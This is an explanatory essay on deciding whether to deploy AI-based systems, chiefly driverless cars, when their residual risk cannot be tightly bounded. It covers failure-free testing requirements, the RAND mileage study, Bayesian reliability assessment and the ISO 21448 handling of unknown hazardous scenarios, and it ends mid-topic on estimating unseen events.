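# Deciding whether to deploy AI when its remaining risk cannot be bounded

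## What residual risk is and why learned components make it hard to bound

Before a driverless car carries passengers on public roads, someone at the company that built it has to sign a release. Suppose the engineers have fixed every fault they found, and the car has passed every test they could devise. Everyone involved knows it will still fail sometimes. The person signing wants to know how often a failure will kill or injure someone, but the engineers have no figure they could defend. That person must either sign without one or keep the car off the road.

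Residual risk is the risk that remains after all planned safety measures are in place. Engineers have well-tried ways of putting an upper limit on it for brakes and jet engines. Those methods work much less well for learned components, which are parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written specification. Driverless cars use learned components to recognise pedestrians. Medical imaging software, factory robots and general-purpose AI models also depend on them, but most of the evidence on how to decide whether to release such systems comes from cars.

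### The basic terms

The vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards. Harm is injury to people or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. One hazard with the car is that it fails to detect a woman crossing the street and keeps driving towards her. The makers can add radar, lower the top speed and keep the car away from roads it handles badly. The risk to her that remains after these measures is residual risk, and some always remains. According to *Safety aspects*, people misunderstand "safe" when they take it to mean protected from all hazards.

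How much risk may remain is partly a moral question. The same guide defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Vehicle standards express the same idea by requiring the absence of "unreasonable risk", which is risk that is unacceptable in its context by society's current moral standards. The introduction to the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) applies this requirement to every hazard, so a good record on motorways would not excuse a bad one with cyclists.

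An acceptance criterion is the condition, fixed in advance, that residual risk must meet before release. It can be a number or a comparison. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that draft United Nations rules from January 2026 require driverless systems to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Somebody still has to turn a phrase like that into a condition that can be tested against evidence.

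A bound is a justified upper limit on how often a given harm will occur, stated with a level of confidence. An example is at most one pedestrian death per 200 million miles, with 95% confidence. If the criterion allows one death per 100 million miles, that bound is enough to show that the system meets it for this hazard. Most disputes about release arise because nobody has such a bound.

### Chance, ignorance and Knight's distinction

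Some of the uncertainty about the car comes from chance, and specialists call this aleatoric. A child may run out from behind a parked van, where no camera could have seen her, and nobody can predict which day that will happen. The rest comes from lack of knowledge and is called epistemic. For example, the engineers may not have collected enough pictures of people on crutches to find out how well the car detects them. More data mainly reduces epistemic uncertainty. This is the kind that makes release hard, because a company that knew its cars would injure one person every 50 million miles could compare that rate with its criterion and decide, even without knowing who would be injured or when.

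An older distinction, from the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), separates "risk", which is doubt that people can measure, from "uncertainty", which is doubt that they cannot. In practice, the difference is whether people can group similar cases. The odds for a die can be calculated from how it is made. A fire insurer cannot calculate the odds from first principles, but can count how many similar buildings burned in past years. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because too few cases resemble this one. Knight thought these situations differed by degree, since no two buildings are exactly alike and few decisions are entirely without precedent.

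(His "risk" is narrower than the safety engineer's. Residual risk, in the engineer's sense, may be measurable or not.)

The person signing for the car is in a position somewhere between the insurer's and the manufacturer's, and has to decide which group of cases this release belongs to. Other companies' driverless cars have different sensors and software. Earlier versions of the same car are more similar, but the engineers have changed the software since. The car's own test miles are closer still, but its makers chose the roads. Any of these groups can be used to estimate the risk, but the person signing has to justify the choice of group.

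Knight conceded that someone facing a single isolated case acts on their best guess whether or not the doubt is measurable. That concession doesn't help much with a fleet of cars, because the same software drives every car, and an estimate of the risk that is ten times too low is too low on every trip. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) describe the job of safety assurance, where certainty is out of reach, as moving decisions from Knight's uncertainty to what he called risk, which is measurable. This is very difficult for learned components.

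### Where a bound usually comes from

Engineers usually derive a bound from analysis of the design, testing, and the operating record. For example, a written specification states what an anti-lock brake controller must do as the wheels slow, so engineers can check the code against it. They can also calculate how often the hardware will break from the known failure rates of its parts. They can test the controller under the conditions the specification lists and, once many identical units are in use, count failures. The operating record can become very strong evidence. In 2022, commercial jets had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights, or one fatal accident in about 25,000 years of daily flying.

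That figure appears in the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report on learned components in physical systems such as vehicles, medical robots and the power grid. The report excludes chatbots and describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. Its best-known comparison is between a leading image classifier's 97% accuracy and the one-in-a-billion error rate that safety engineers commonly expect. In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, committee chair George Pappas calls this a "critical gap".

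The comparison is a little unfair, because the 97% is measured on single pictures, whereas engineers usually state failure rates for whole systems, often per hour of operation. A car that misses a pedestrian in one video frame will normally detect her in the next. Even so, the two figures differ by a factor of thirty million, and if classifiers had improved a hundredfold since 2024, they would still differ by a factor of 300,000.

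The committee's answer is to build a system that is more reliable than its parts, for instance by adding radar and lidar (a laser scanner) to the cameras. Bounding the risk of such a system requires evidence about how often its parts fail at once. Six detectors that each miss 3% of pedestrians would all miss the same one less than once in a billion times if their misses were independent, but they aren't, because thick fog degrades cameras and lidar together. We therefore still need to know what anyone can establish about a learned component. The example here is a pedestrian detector, a neural network that takes in camera images and outputs the positions of the people in them.

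### No complete specification to check

The first difficulty is in analysing the design, because there is no complete statement of what the detector should do. People recognise a pedestrian easily, but nobody can define one in terms of pixels. The developers instead supply labelled examples, which are in effect the specification. The National Academies committee points out that this specification will always be incomplete, since nobody can collect every possible combination of camera image and laser scan. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that a person who looks roughly halfway between two people in the training set should get a response that would suit both of them. The labels also contain mistakes, such as when an annotator forgets to draw a box around a person.

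Engineers also cannot find the gaps by inspecting the network. The behaviour of a large network depends on millions or billions of numerical parameters, and there is no known way to tell from them which kinds of pedestrian the training missed. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, exists for neural networks but covers only narrow properties, for example that the output stays the same when the pixels change by less than a set amount. Such a proof does not show that the network will recognise a man in a carnival costume as a pedestrian. At the time of the committee's report, formal verification also did not scale to large networks. Stronger proof tools would help with scale, but engineers would still lack a statement of what to prove.

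### No finite list of situations

Most of the evidence must therefore come from testing. Showing a very low failure rate by testing takes an enormous number of trials for any system, learned or not. For the pedestrian detector, choosing the trials is also a problem.

The failure rate that matters is an average over everything the car will meet. Write *p(x)* for how often situation *x* occurs on the road, and let *f(x)* be 1 if the detector fails in that situation and 0 if it does not. The true rate is then

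Σ *p(x)* · *f(x)*, summed over all situations.

Engineers can measure *f* for the situations they try, but they do not know *p*, and the list of situations is endless. The simplest kind of test divides the number of failures in a sample by the sample's size, which treats every situation in the sample as equally common on the road. Burton and Herd call the unknown difference between the estimated failure rate and the real one the "assurance gap".

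Suppose, for illustration, that the detector misses 0.01% of pedestrians in ordinary conditions and 5% of those in dark clothes on unlit roads. If dark, unlit cases make up 1% of the test, the overall miss rate is 0.06%. In a city where they make up 4% of encounters, the same detector misses 0.21%, more than three times as many. Training tends to produce this unevenness, because a learning method that minimises average error sacrifices accuracy on rare cases to improve it on common ones. The committee describes the same effect in medicine, when a hospital with many veterans or rural patients adopts an imaging system trained at a university hospital.

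A model can also score well on a test for the wrong reason. One image classifier that told bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. A pedestrian detector might similarly rely on pavements or zebra crossings and do well in every test that contained them. A confidence interval doesn't protect against this, because it only accounts for chance variation among pictures like those in the test. Engineers often have only their judgement to decide whether the detector will see similar pictures on the street.

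Designers build novelty detectors so that a car can slow down when it sees something unfamiliar, even if it can't recognise the object. These detectors reduce risk, but they are usually learned components too. To measure a detector's error rate, engineers hold back some unusual objects from training and count how many it flags. The result carries over to the road only if those objects are a fair sample of the unfamiliar things the car will meet, and the National Academies committee found that nobody can check this before deployment. Engineers will also normally want to train on pictures of a new kind of object once they have them, and then the object is no longer new to the system.

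Failures of this sort involve no broken part, so the car industry has a separate standard for them. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns harm from a system that works as built but whose design or specification falls short. Its users try to shrink the set of hazardous scenarios, especially those nobody has yet identified. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) analyse a case from hands-off motorway driving. The perception software wrongly classes a stretch of road as suitable, the feature switches on, and the driver lets go of the wheel when the car still needs steering. A conventional analysis of malfunctions had put this function in the lowest class, which requires no special safety measures. When Abbaspour and colleagues looked for harm without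 malfunction, they found a hazard that could cause severe injury. The case comes from an analysis rather than an accident report, but it shows how a search for faults can miss hazards from a learned component that has no fault.

### A system that keeps changing

A long operating record is the best evidence anyone can have. Counting injuries as the cars drive gets around the unknown *p(x)* up to a point, because the road supplies situations in their true proportions. But the record comes only after the release, when the person approving it needed the evidence before, and it covers only the version of the software that produced it.

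A detector that nobody updates gets worse as new kinds of scooter and delivery robot appear on the streets. The committee therefore treats continual retraining as a requirement for systems in what it calls open worlds, where novel things turn up even under the conditions the designers planned for. Engineers have to notice the novelty, collect data on it, retrain the network and adjust the rest of the car to match. But retraining can alter any of the network's parameters, so an update that teaches the detector about scooters may also change how well it detects wheelchairs. In Knight's terms, miles driven before and after an update no longer belong to one group of like cases. The earlier miles are still some evidence of the new version's safety, but how much depends on an argument that the new version is at least as good as the old one wherever it matters, and support for that argument comes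 mostly from testing.

When engineers update a brake controller's software, they can often trace which functions the change affects and recheck those. They have no comparable way to show that retraining a neural network left the rest of its behavior unchanged.

### What "cannot be bounded" means

A residual risk cannot be bounded when nobody can justify, before release, a bound tight enough for the decision. Some looser bound is always available. For example, a car cannot hit more pedestrians than it encounters, and a few million miles without a death would support a limit of perhaps one death per million miles. If the criterion is one death per hundred million miles, that limit is too loose to show that the car meets it.

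So saying that the remaining risk cannot be bounded does not imply that it is high. The car may be far safer than any human driver, and its makers may have good reason to think so. They also know how often the detector misses people in each kind of scene they tested, which conditions it handles badly, and what the other sensors catch. Whether the risk counts as bounded depends on the decision. An upper limit on risk that is much too loose for a national fleet at motorway speed might be tight enough for ten shuttles at walking pace, where low speed and short stopping distances limit the harm whatever the detector does.

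People who have to decide without a tight bound on the risk have taken four main views. Some rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Others would release the system if it causes less harm overall than the people it would replace. A third group favours staged release, in which exposure starts small and increases as the operating record grows. The most cautious would keep the system out of use until its makers have shown that it is safe.

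## How much failure-free testing a safety claim needs

Suppose the company tests its cars with a safety driver in each, and together they cover ten million miles without a death. The person signing the release wants to use that record to bound the death rate, but the bound it gives is discouragingly high.

### The 3/p rule

Assume that every mile carries the same chance *p* of a fatal crash, and that the outcome of one mile has no effect on any other. The chance of one safe mile is 1 − *p*, so the chance of *n* safe miles in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. If the true rate were *p* or higher, a record of *n* miles without a death would therefore occur with a probability of at most e^(−*pn*). Setting this to 5% gives

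*pn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, or *n* ≈ 3/*p*.

After 3/*p* miles without a death, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the death rate is below *p* per mile. If the rate were *p*, there would be three deaths on average over that distance, and none about 5% of the time. Ten million miles without a death therefore support a limit of about one death per 3.3 million miles. The American average is roughly one death per 92 million miles, so this limit is nearly thirty times too high to show that the car is as safe as the average driver.

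The 95% means that a car with a death rate of *p* or more would have at least one death during the test at least 95% of the time. It is often misread as the probability that this particular car is safe enough, which also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe about the car before the test.

If one person dies during the test, the engineer instead calculates the probability of at most one death. With *m* = *pn*, this probability is e^(−*m*)(1 + *m*), which falls to 5% when *m* is 4.74, so the required distance rises from 3/*p* to 4.74/*p*. It is 6.3/*p* with two deaths and 7.75/*p* with three. The company has to fix the length of the test in advance. If it keeps driving after each death until it reaches the new required distance, it gives itself several chances to pass, and the real confidence is below 95%.

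### The RAND mileage study

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the US research institute RAND. Their benchmark was the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 2.996 (the unrounded 3) by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives 275 million miles without a death. They imagined a fleet of 100 test cars, larger than any they knew of, driving day and night all year at an average of 25 miles per hour. It would cover about 22 million miles a year, so it would need 12.5 years. Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. A bigger fleet, such as Waymo's today, would cover the same 275 million miles in fewer years.

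A self-driving car that is safer than human drivers could easily fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. A car with half the human death rate would pass 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the human rate would pass 74% of the time. A car with the same death rate as human drivers would pass only 5% of the time.

Showing that a car is better than people takes much longer. Let *H* be the human death rate and *λ* the car's. For 95% confidence, and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, Kalra and Paddock's formula is

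*n* = *λ* × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (*H* − *λ*)]².

Because the difference between the rates is squared in the calculation, halving a small improvement roughly quadruples the miles needed to detect it. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers takes 11 billion miles. With 5 billion miles, the company would have only an even chance of showing this. If the car is 5% safer, the test takes 215 billion miles, which the fleet would need nearly 10,000 years to drive.

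| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The car's rate to within 20%, if it is near the human rate | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
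| Rate below the human rate, if the car is 20% safer (80% chance of success) | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

A large fleet can do enough testing to support claims about injuries and crashes. Inferring the death rate from those results assumes that driverless cars kill people in the same proportion of their crashes as human drivers do. That assumption would be false for a car that avoided most minor collisions but still occasionally hit a pedestrian at speed.

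The human benchmark has hardly changed since the RAND study, although it rose considerably in between. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, estimates in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) that there were 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, down from a peak of 1.38 in 2021. Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, reports 1.02 for the first half of 2026, though the rate for the first half of a year is usually lower than for the full year.

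Differences between places are larger. For 2025, NHTSA puts Arizona at 1.50 deaths per 100 million miles and Massachusetts at 0.57. By the 3/*p* rule, a company would need 200 million miles without a death to show that its cars match the average driver in Arizona, and about 525 million in Massachusetts. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Koopman (2025) warns that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering baseline, for example by comparing their cars' miles in easy conditions with an average that includes dangerous ones.

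### One failure in a billion hours

Requirements for aircraft are much stricter. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most frequently quoted one as less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a thousand aircraft flying for thirty years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. Under the 3/*p* rule, showing that a system meets this requirement would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

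Butler and Finelli looked for ways around such figures in their 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example was ten times stricter again, with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. A single test system would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Testing ten thousand copies would reduce this to 114 years, but the equipment is so expensive that engineers can rarely afford to test more than ten.

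Faster testing helps only with systems that receive inputs slowly in use. If a program receives one input a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, they can reach the same target in about 16 days. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves little or no time.

Engineers also hoped to extrapolate by removing each bug as it appears, plotting how the failure rate falls, and extending the curve. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Even if the trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.) The bugs that cause frequent failures turn up first, so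 each later one takes longer to find, and removing it improves the program less.

The most attractive idea was redundancy, in which three teams separately write versions of the same program and the system acts on the majority's output. Suppose each version is wrong once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, at least two of them are wrong together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, this comes to about one system failure in 100 million hours, and engineers would only have to measure failure rates of one in a million. But Butler and Finelli showed that without independence, the same three versions could produce a system that fails as often as once in a hundred hours.

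Engineers can't establish independence by testing either. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Independent versions would then fail in pairs about once in ten billion hours. Suppose the true figure is once in ten million. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers who took that as proof of independence would estimate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low.

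There is also direct evidence against independence. In the best-known experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the teams never influence each other, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each version fails on a tenth of those, and that none fails on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in a thousand. If the failures were independent, two given versions would fail together on one input in a million, but here they do so on one in ten thousand. The fog that degrades both cameras and lidar is a hard input in this sense. Two neural networks probably share hard inputs too if their developers trained them on similar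 pictures.

### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini also used Bayesian inference to estimate how long a system that has run for *t* hours without failing is likely to keep going. The assessor starts with a prior, which is a judgment of how plausible each possible failure rate is before the test, and then gives more weight to the rates that make the failure-free record more likely.

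Take an assessor who has no idea of the failure rate *λ* and treats every value as equally plausible. A system with rate *λ* survives *t* hours with probability e^(−*λt*), so after the test the plausibility of each rate is proportional to e^(−*λt*). Scaled so that the total is one, this becomes *t*·e^(−*λt*). The chance of surviving another *s* hours is e^(−*λs*) averaged over those weights:

∫ *t*·e^(−*λt*) · e^(−*λs*) d*λ* = *t* / (*t* + *s*), with *λ* running from zero to infinity.

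When *s* equals *t*, the probability is one half, so a thousand failure-free hours give an even chance of another thousand. They give a 99% chance of getting through the next ten hours without a failure, but only about one chance in a thousand of getting through the next million. This assessor would need to observe a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds of another billion.

The same assumption also gives the 3/*p* rule. After *n* clean miles, this assessor's probability that the rate is below *p* is 1 − e^(−*pn*), which reaches 95% when *n* is 3/*p*. So for someone who started with no idea of the rate, it is correct to read "95% confidence" as a 95% probability that the rate is below *p*, although that reading is otherwise a common mistake.

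An assessor who already has good reason to trust the system can claim more. But in Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who needs a median of a million hours to failure and can test for only a thousand hours must be almost certain the system meets that target before testing begins. They found the usual sources of such confidence weak. For example, if a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system every time in *n* projects, and the assessor began with no opinion of the method, the chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the assessor should still allow one chance in twelve that the eleventh system falls short.

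### Conservative Bayesian inference

A full prior assigns a plausibility to every possible failure rate, and nobody has grounds for that much detail. The details hardly matter when there is plenty of data, but with only a few million miles and no deaths, an arbitrary choice of prior can determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference lets the assessor state only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% sure that the car meets its design goal". Infinitely many full priors are consistent with that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim, so the result does not overstate confidence, whichever of those priors is right.

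Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how much failure-free testing is needed for the RAND benchmark. In their example, a company wants to claim that its car's death rate is below *p*, the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Its design goal, *ε*, is a hundred times lower. Before road testing, the assessor is 90% sure that the car meets this goal.

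If nobody dies in the test, the least favourable prior puts the whole 90% exactly at *ε*, so that the car only just meets its goal. It puts the other 10% just above *p*, because the unsafe car most likely to produce a clean record is one that only just misses the claim. The assessor therefore starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the claim and wants 19 to 1, which is 95%. Each clean mile favours the safer car slightly, and *n* of them multiply the odds by e^((*p* − *ε*)*n*). So the company needs

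*n* = ln(19/9) / (*p* − *ε*) = 0.747 / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles.

This is a quarter of the 275 million miles in the RAND study. But if the assessor is only 10% sure at the start, the same formula gives 476 million miles. The two methods give the same figure when the assessor starts out about 50% sure.

Under the formula, those 69 million miles of driving raised the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 95%, and an assessor who started at 95% would have needed no miles. The safety case depends mostly on the assessor being 90% sure, before any road test, that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers.

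A strong prior reduces the miles a company must test only if nobody dies. One death raises the requirement in Zhao and colleagues' formula from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million under the extended 3/*p* rule. They use the least favourable version of the 90% belief, which puts the car near the lowest death rate that current technology allows. They set that floor at one death per million billion miles, where a death is almost impossible, so a single death counts heavily against the belief.

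To justify such a prior for a learned system, Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation and, above all, safety subsystems without learned components, such as a simple monitor that stops the car. Engineers can verify such a monitor by conventional methods, and the record of similar monitors verified in the same way would show what fraction turned out to be free of dangerous faults. This design is sensible and probably the best available source of prior confidence. But the monitor has to stop the car at the right time, and if it relies on a learned detector to recognize pedestrians, the verification doesn't cover the step most likely to go wrong.

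A track record of whole cars would be more direct evidence, but it would have to be long. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an assessor who starts with no opinion needs eight earlier cars from the same process, all a hundred times safer than people, to reach 90% confidence in a new one. Confirming that level of safety for one car by the 3/*p* rule would take 27 billion miles without a death. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues acknowledged that finding support for strong enough priors "remains an unsolved problem".

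The method is more practical when the requirement is less strict. For a farm or factory vehicle that is allowed to fail once in a thousand miles, Zhao and colleagues found that a strong prior reduces the failure-free miles needed from about three thousand to below a thousand.

### When the assumptions fail

All these figures rest on a constant failure rate, independent miles, test conditions like real use and unchanged software.

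**Constant rate.** If the risk varies from mile to mile, the 3/*p* rule still bounds the average risk, because the chance of a clean record depends on the sum of the risks. A rate that drifts over time is a bigger problem. Butler and Finelli point out that engineers would then have to estimate the rate separately for each period, which takes even more testing. For cars whose learned parts keep changing, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the overall rate may stay roughly constant if a fixed safety monitor catches most dangerous errors. They call this only a first approximation, because a new version of the learned part makes different errors for the monitor to catch.

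**Test conditions.** The rule bounds the average risk over the test miles. The bound applies to the service only if the mix of situations, the unknown *p(x)* from the pedestrian detector example, stays the same. Simulation can supply billions of miles, but they count as evidence only to the extent that the simulator reproduces real roads, including rare situations. When a safety driver takes over, engineers have to judge whether the car would otherwise have crashed, so the failure count depends partly on their opinion.

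A car that misreads a wet road at dusk may make the same mistake for the next ten miles, so those miles may not be independent tests. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) allowed for some doubt about independence and took the least favourable prior. They found that a long run of successes can eventually lower confidence in the system.

In one of their examples, an assessor is 75% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses and wants to claim that it fails less than once in 10,000. If each test merely repeats the outcome of the one before, a system slightly worse than the claim would almost certainly pass the first test and then all the others. A system that fails once in 100,000 independent uses has less than one chance in 20,000 of passing a million tests. A million tests without a failure are therefore far more likely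 with the first system and its repeated tests than with the second and its independent ones.

Ordinary mistakes can have the same effect as perfect repetition. The test routes may leave out every unlit road, or the software that scores the tests may overlook a type of failure. Even a small doubt about independence can greatly weaken a safety claim. In another example, 100,000 failure-free tests support a limit of about one failure in 21,000 uses if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, but only one in ten if the assessor sees a 0.35% chance that they are not.

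This is a worst case, and assessors can avoid it if they have other evidence that the tests are varied and the scoring works. They can also avoid it if the system may be free of faults, as a simple shutdown system for a nuclear reactor might be. Confidence then keeps rising with each clean test, though it levels off below certainty. Nobody expects a driverless car's software to be free of faults, however. A few failures can help, because they rule out perfect repetition between tests, but each one greatly increases the testing still required.

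The assumption that the software stays unchanged is the hardest to defend for cars, whose updates may come weekly, as Koopman notes. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old version's record counts toward the new one. Suppose the old version has just met the human benchmark with 69 million failure-free miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million failure-free miles. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version did, because the assessor's weak belief that the new version is no worse replaces the strong belief that it meets the design goal. The same figures apply when a company moves an unchanged car to a new city.

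Discarding the miles driven by earlier versions would leave very little evidence. The RAND study's fleet covers about 420,000 miles in a week. If each weekly version were judged only on its own miles, a week without a death would support an upper limit of one death per 140,000 miles, about 650 times the human rate.

Companies can point to a long trend of improvement instead. Zhao and colleagues fitted eight growth models to 51 months of Waymo's reports on how often its test cars handed control to a human. The better models predicted a typical distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next handover. The researchers recommend such forecasts for planning tests but reject them as grounds for a safety claim. The latest update may have made the car much worse, and the models would not reflect this until the next failure.

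## Unknown hazardous scenarios in the driving standard ISO 21448

Engineers can use the number of miles driven to measure how often a car has failed, but not to predict what it will fail at next. To reduce the risk, they have to look for the situations that cause harm. The car industry's main guide to that search is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers systems that use complex sensors and algorithms to interpret their surroundings, from emergency braking to driverless cars.

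### Harm with nothing broken

Carmakers already had a safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262. They use it to look for malfunctions, such as a broken circuit or a software bug, and assume that a car is safe if it works as intended. ISO 21448 covers cars that behave dangerously without such a fault. According to its 2021 draft, a car may misperceive the scene, cope badly with a change in the weather, or make a decision that people nearby do not expect.

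ISO 21448 covers misuse that designers can reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops paying attention because the car steers itself. It excludes hacking, well-understood functions such as airbags, and deliberate abuse such as attaching a fake hand to the wheel to fool a sensor.

In 2024 ISO added ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI components in road vehicles, which includes guidance on their training data. But Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) note in *When and How Severely* that automotive safety standards do not yet cover vision-language-action planners, large neural networks that turn camera images into a driving path and a written reason for it.

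Engineers who use ISO 21448 sort scenarios by whether they have identified them and whether they would make the car behave dangerously. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list the four areas that result:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 2 | Area 1 |
| **Unknown** | Area 3 | Area 4 |

The aim of ISO 21448 is to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Engineers can deal with a known hazardous scenario by redesigning the car or restricting where it drives. They have to find an unknown one before they can do either, so a successful search initially adds to the list of known hazards.

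### One scenario from discovery to release

Koopman's *Coverage Driven Metrics* (2020) tells the story of a self-driving car tested in Australia. The car estimated its distance from an animal by assuming that the animal's feet were on the ground, which fails for a kangaroo in mid-hop. The hopping kangaroo was an unknown hazardous scenario until the car encountered one. A billion miles of simulation would not have revealed it unless someone had thought to include kangaroos.

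*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the standard clause by clause. A team following the standard might handle the kangaroo as follows.

Under clause 6.5, engineers set acceptance criteria for residual risk early in the project, such as a maximum accident rate per mile based on traffic statistics. ISO also suggests comparing an unwanted tug on the steering from lane-keeping assistance with a gust of side wind, which drivers already cope with. A criterion can be justified on several grounds, including that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, that the system is at least as good as existing ones, or that it has a positive risk balance, meaning it causes less harm overall than the human activity it replaces.

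Once engineers discover the kangaroo scenario, they trace its cause. The standard calls the hop a triggering condition and the system's reliance on the animal's feet to judge distance a functional insufficiency. The engineers might measure the distance with lidar instead, or keep the car off country roads at dusk. Under clause 10, they then evaluate the scenario as a known one, checking the sensors, the planning software, the brakes and finally the whole car, perhaps with a dummy kangaroo on a test track. If the car now reacts correctly, the scenario is known and no longer hazardous.

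Clause 11 covers hazardous scenarios that the engineers have still not thought of. They have to show that the residual risk from these unknown scenarios also meets the criterion, and the recommended methods include exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests. A good team would also look for such scenarios without more driving, for example by asking what else leaves the ground, which might lead them to think of a deer jumping a fence.

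Under clause 12, the company reviews the evidence, sets out its argument that the car is safe enough (in effect, a safety case), and decides whether to recommend release. Clause 13 requires it to keep monitoring the cars in service, partly to check whether its estimate of residual risk was right. If a car misjudges its distance from a child on a trampoline, the engineers revisit the analysis.

A company can release a car under ISO 21448 while unknown hazardous scenarios remain, if it can justify the claim that they add little enough risk. That claim usually depends on the number of miles driven in testing.

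### From a criterion to a number of miles

A validation target is the amount of testing, with a pass mark, needed to show that a system meets its acceptance criterion. Betschinske and colleagues work through an example from the standard's Annex C, about automatic emergency braking. The hazard is that the car brakes for no reason and the car behind runs into it. The acceptance criterion is that such braking must happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions.

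The engineers divide the miles that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. Suppose the answer is one collision per 2 million miles, and the company adds a safety factor of 1.5. The acceptable rate *r* is then one unintended braking per 3 million miles. The distance the company must drive without one is

*τ* = −ln(*α*) / *r*,

where *α* is the chance that a system exactly at the limit passes by luck. This is the 3/*p* rule with the confidence level left open. At 95% confidence (*α* = 0.05), the target is 9 million miles, and at 99% it is 13.8 million. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the annex uses 67%, which gives only 3.3 million miles, and a system exactly at the limit would pass that test one time in three. The standard sets no minimum confidence level.

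The annex also offers a way to shorten the test, because most unintended braking harms nobody. If another car is close behind in one case out of five, and its driver fails to stop in time in a tenth of those, only one unintended braking in fifty causes a collision. The acceptable rate then rises to one per 60,000 miles, and the 95% target falls to 180,000 miles, a fiftieth of its former length. This reduction depends entirely on two estimated fractions, and Betschinske and colleagues point out that the calculation does not account for the uncertainty in these fractions. The fractions can also depend on the system, since a self-driving car influences which situations it gets into.

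If the criterion for a driverless car is based on deaths, the same formula again requires hundreds of millions of miles of testing. A draft of another specification, ISO/TS 5083, avoids this by suggesting that cars that drive themselves but can hand control back to a person need about as much road testing as current driver assistance systems. That amount is practical, but it doesn't follow from the formula.

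Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways of reducing the distance and found none that could fully replace road testing. One of the more promising is to extrapolate from near misses. Engineers record how close the car came to each collision, fit a curve to the closest calls, and estimate how often the gap would shrink to zero. In earlier research this gave collision rates consistent with traffic statistics after much less driving, although the results depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness. The method also needs near misses of the relevant kind, so it cannot estimate the risk from a hazard the car has never encountered, such as a kangaroo.

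### Estimating the chance of something new

Statisticians can estimate how often scenarios from the unknown area will turn up, even though nobody can count scenarios they have not thought of. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the method while trying to break the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

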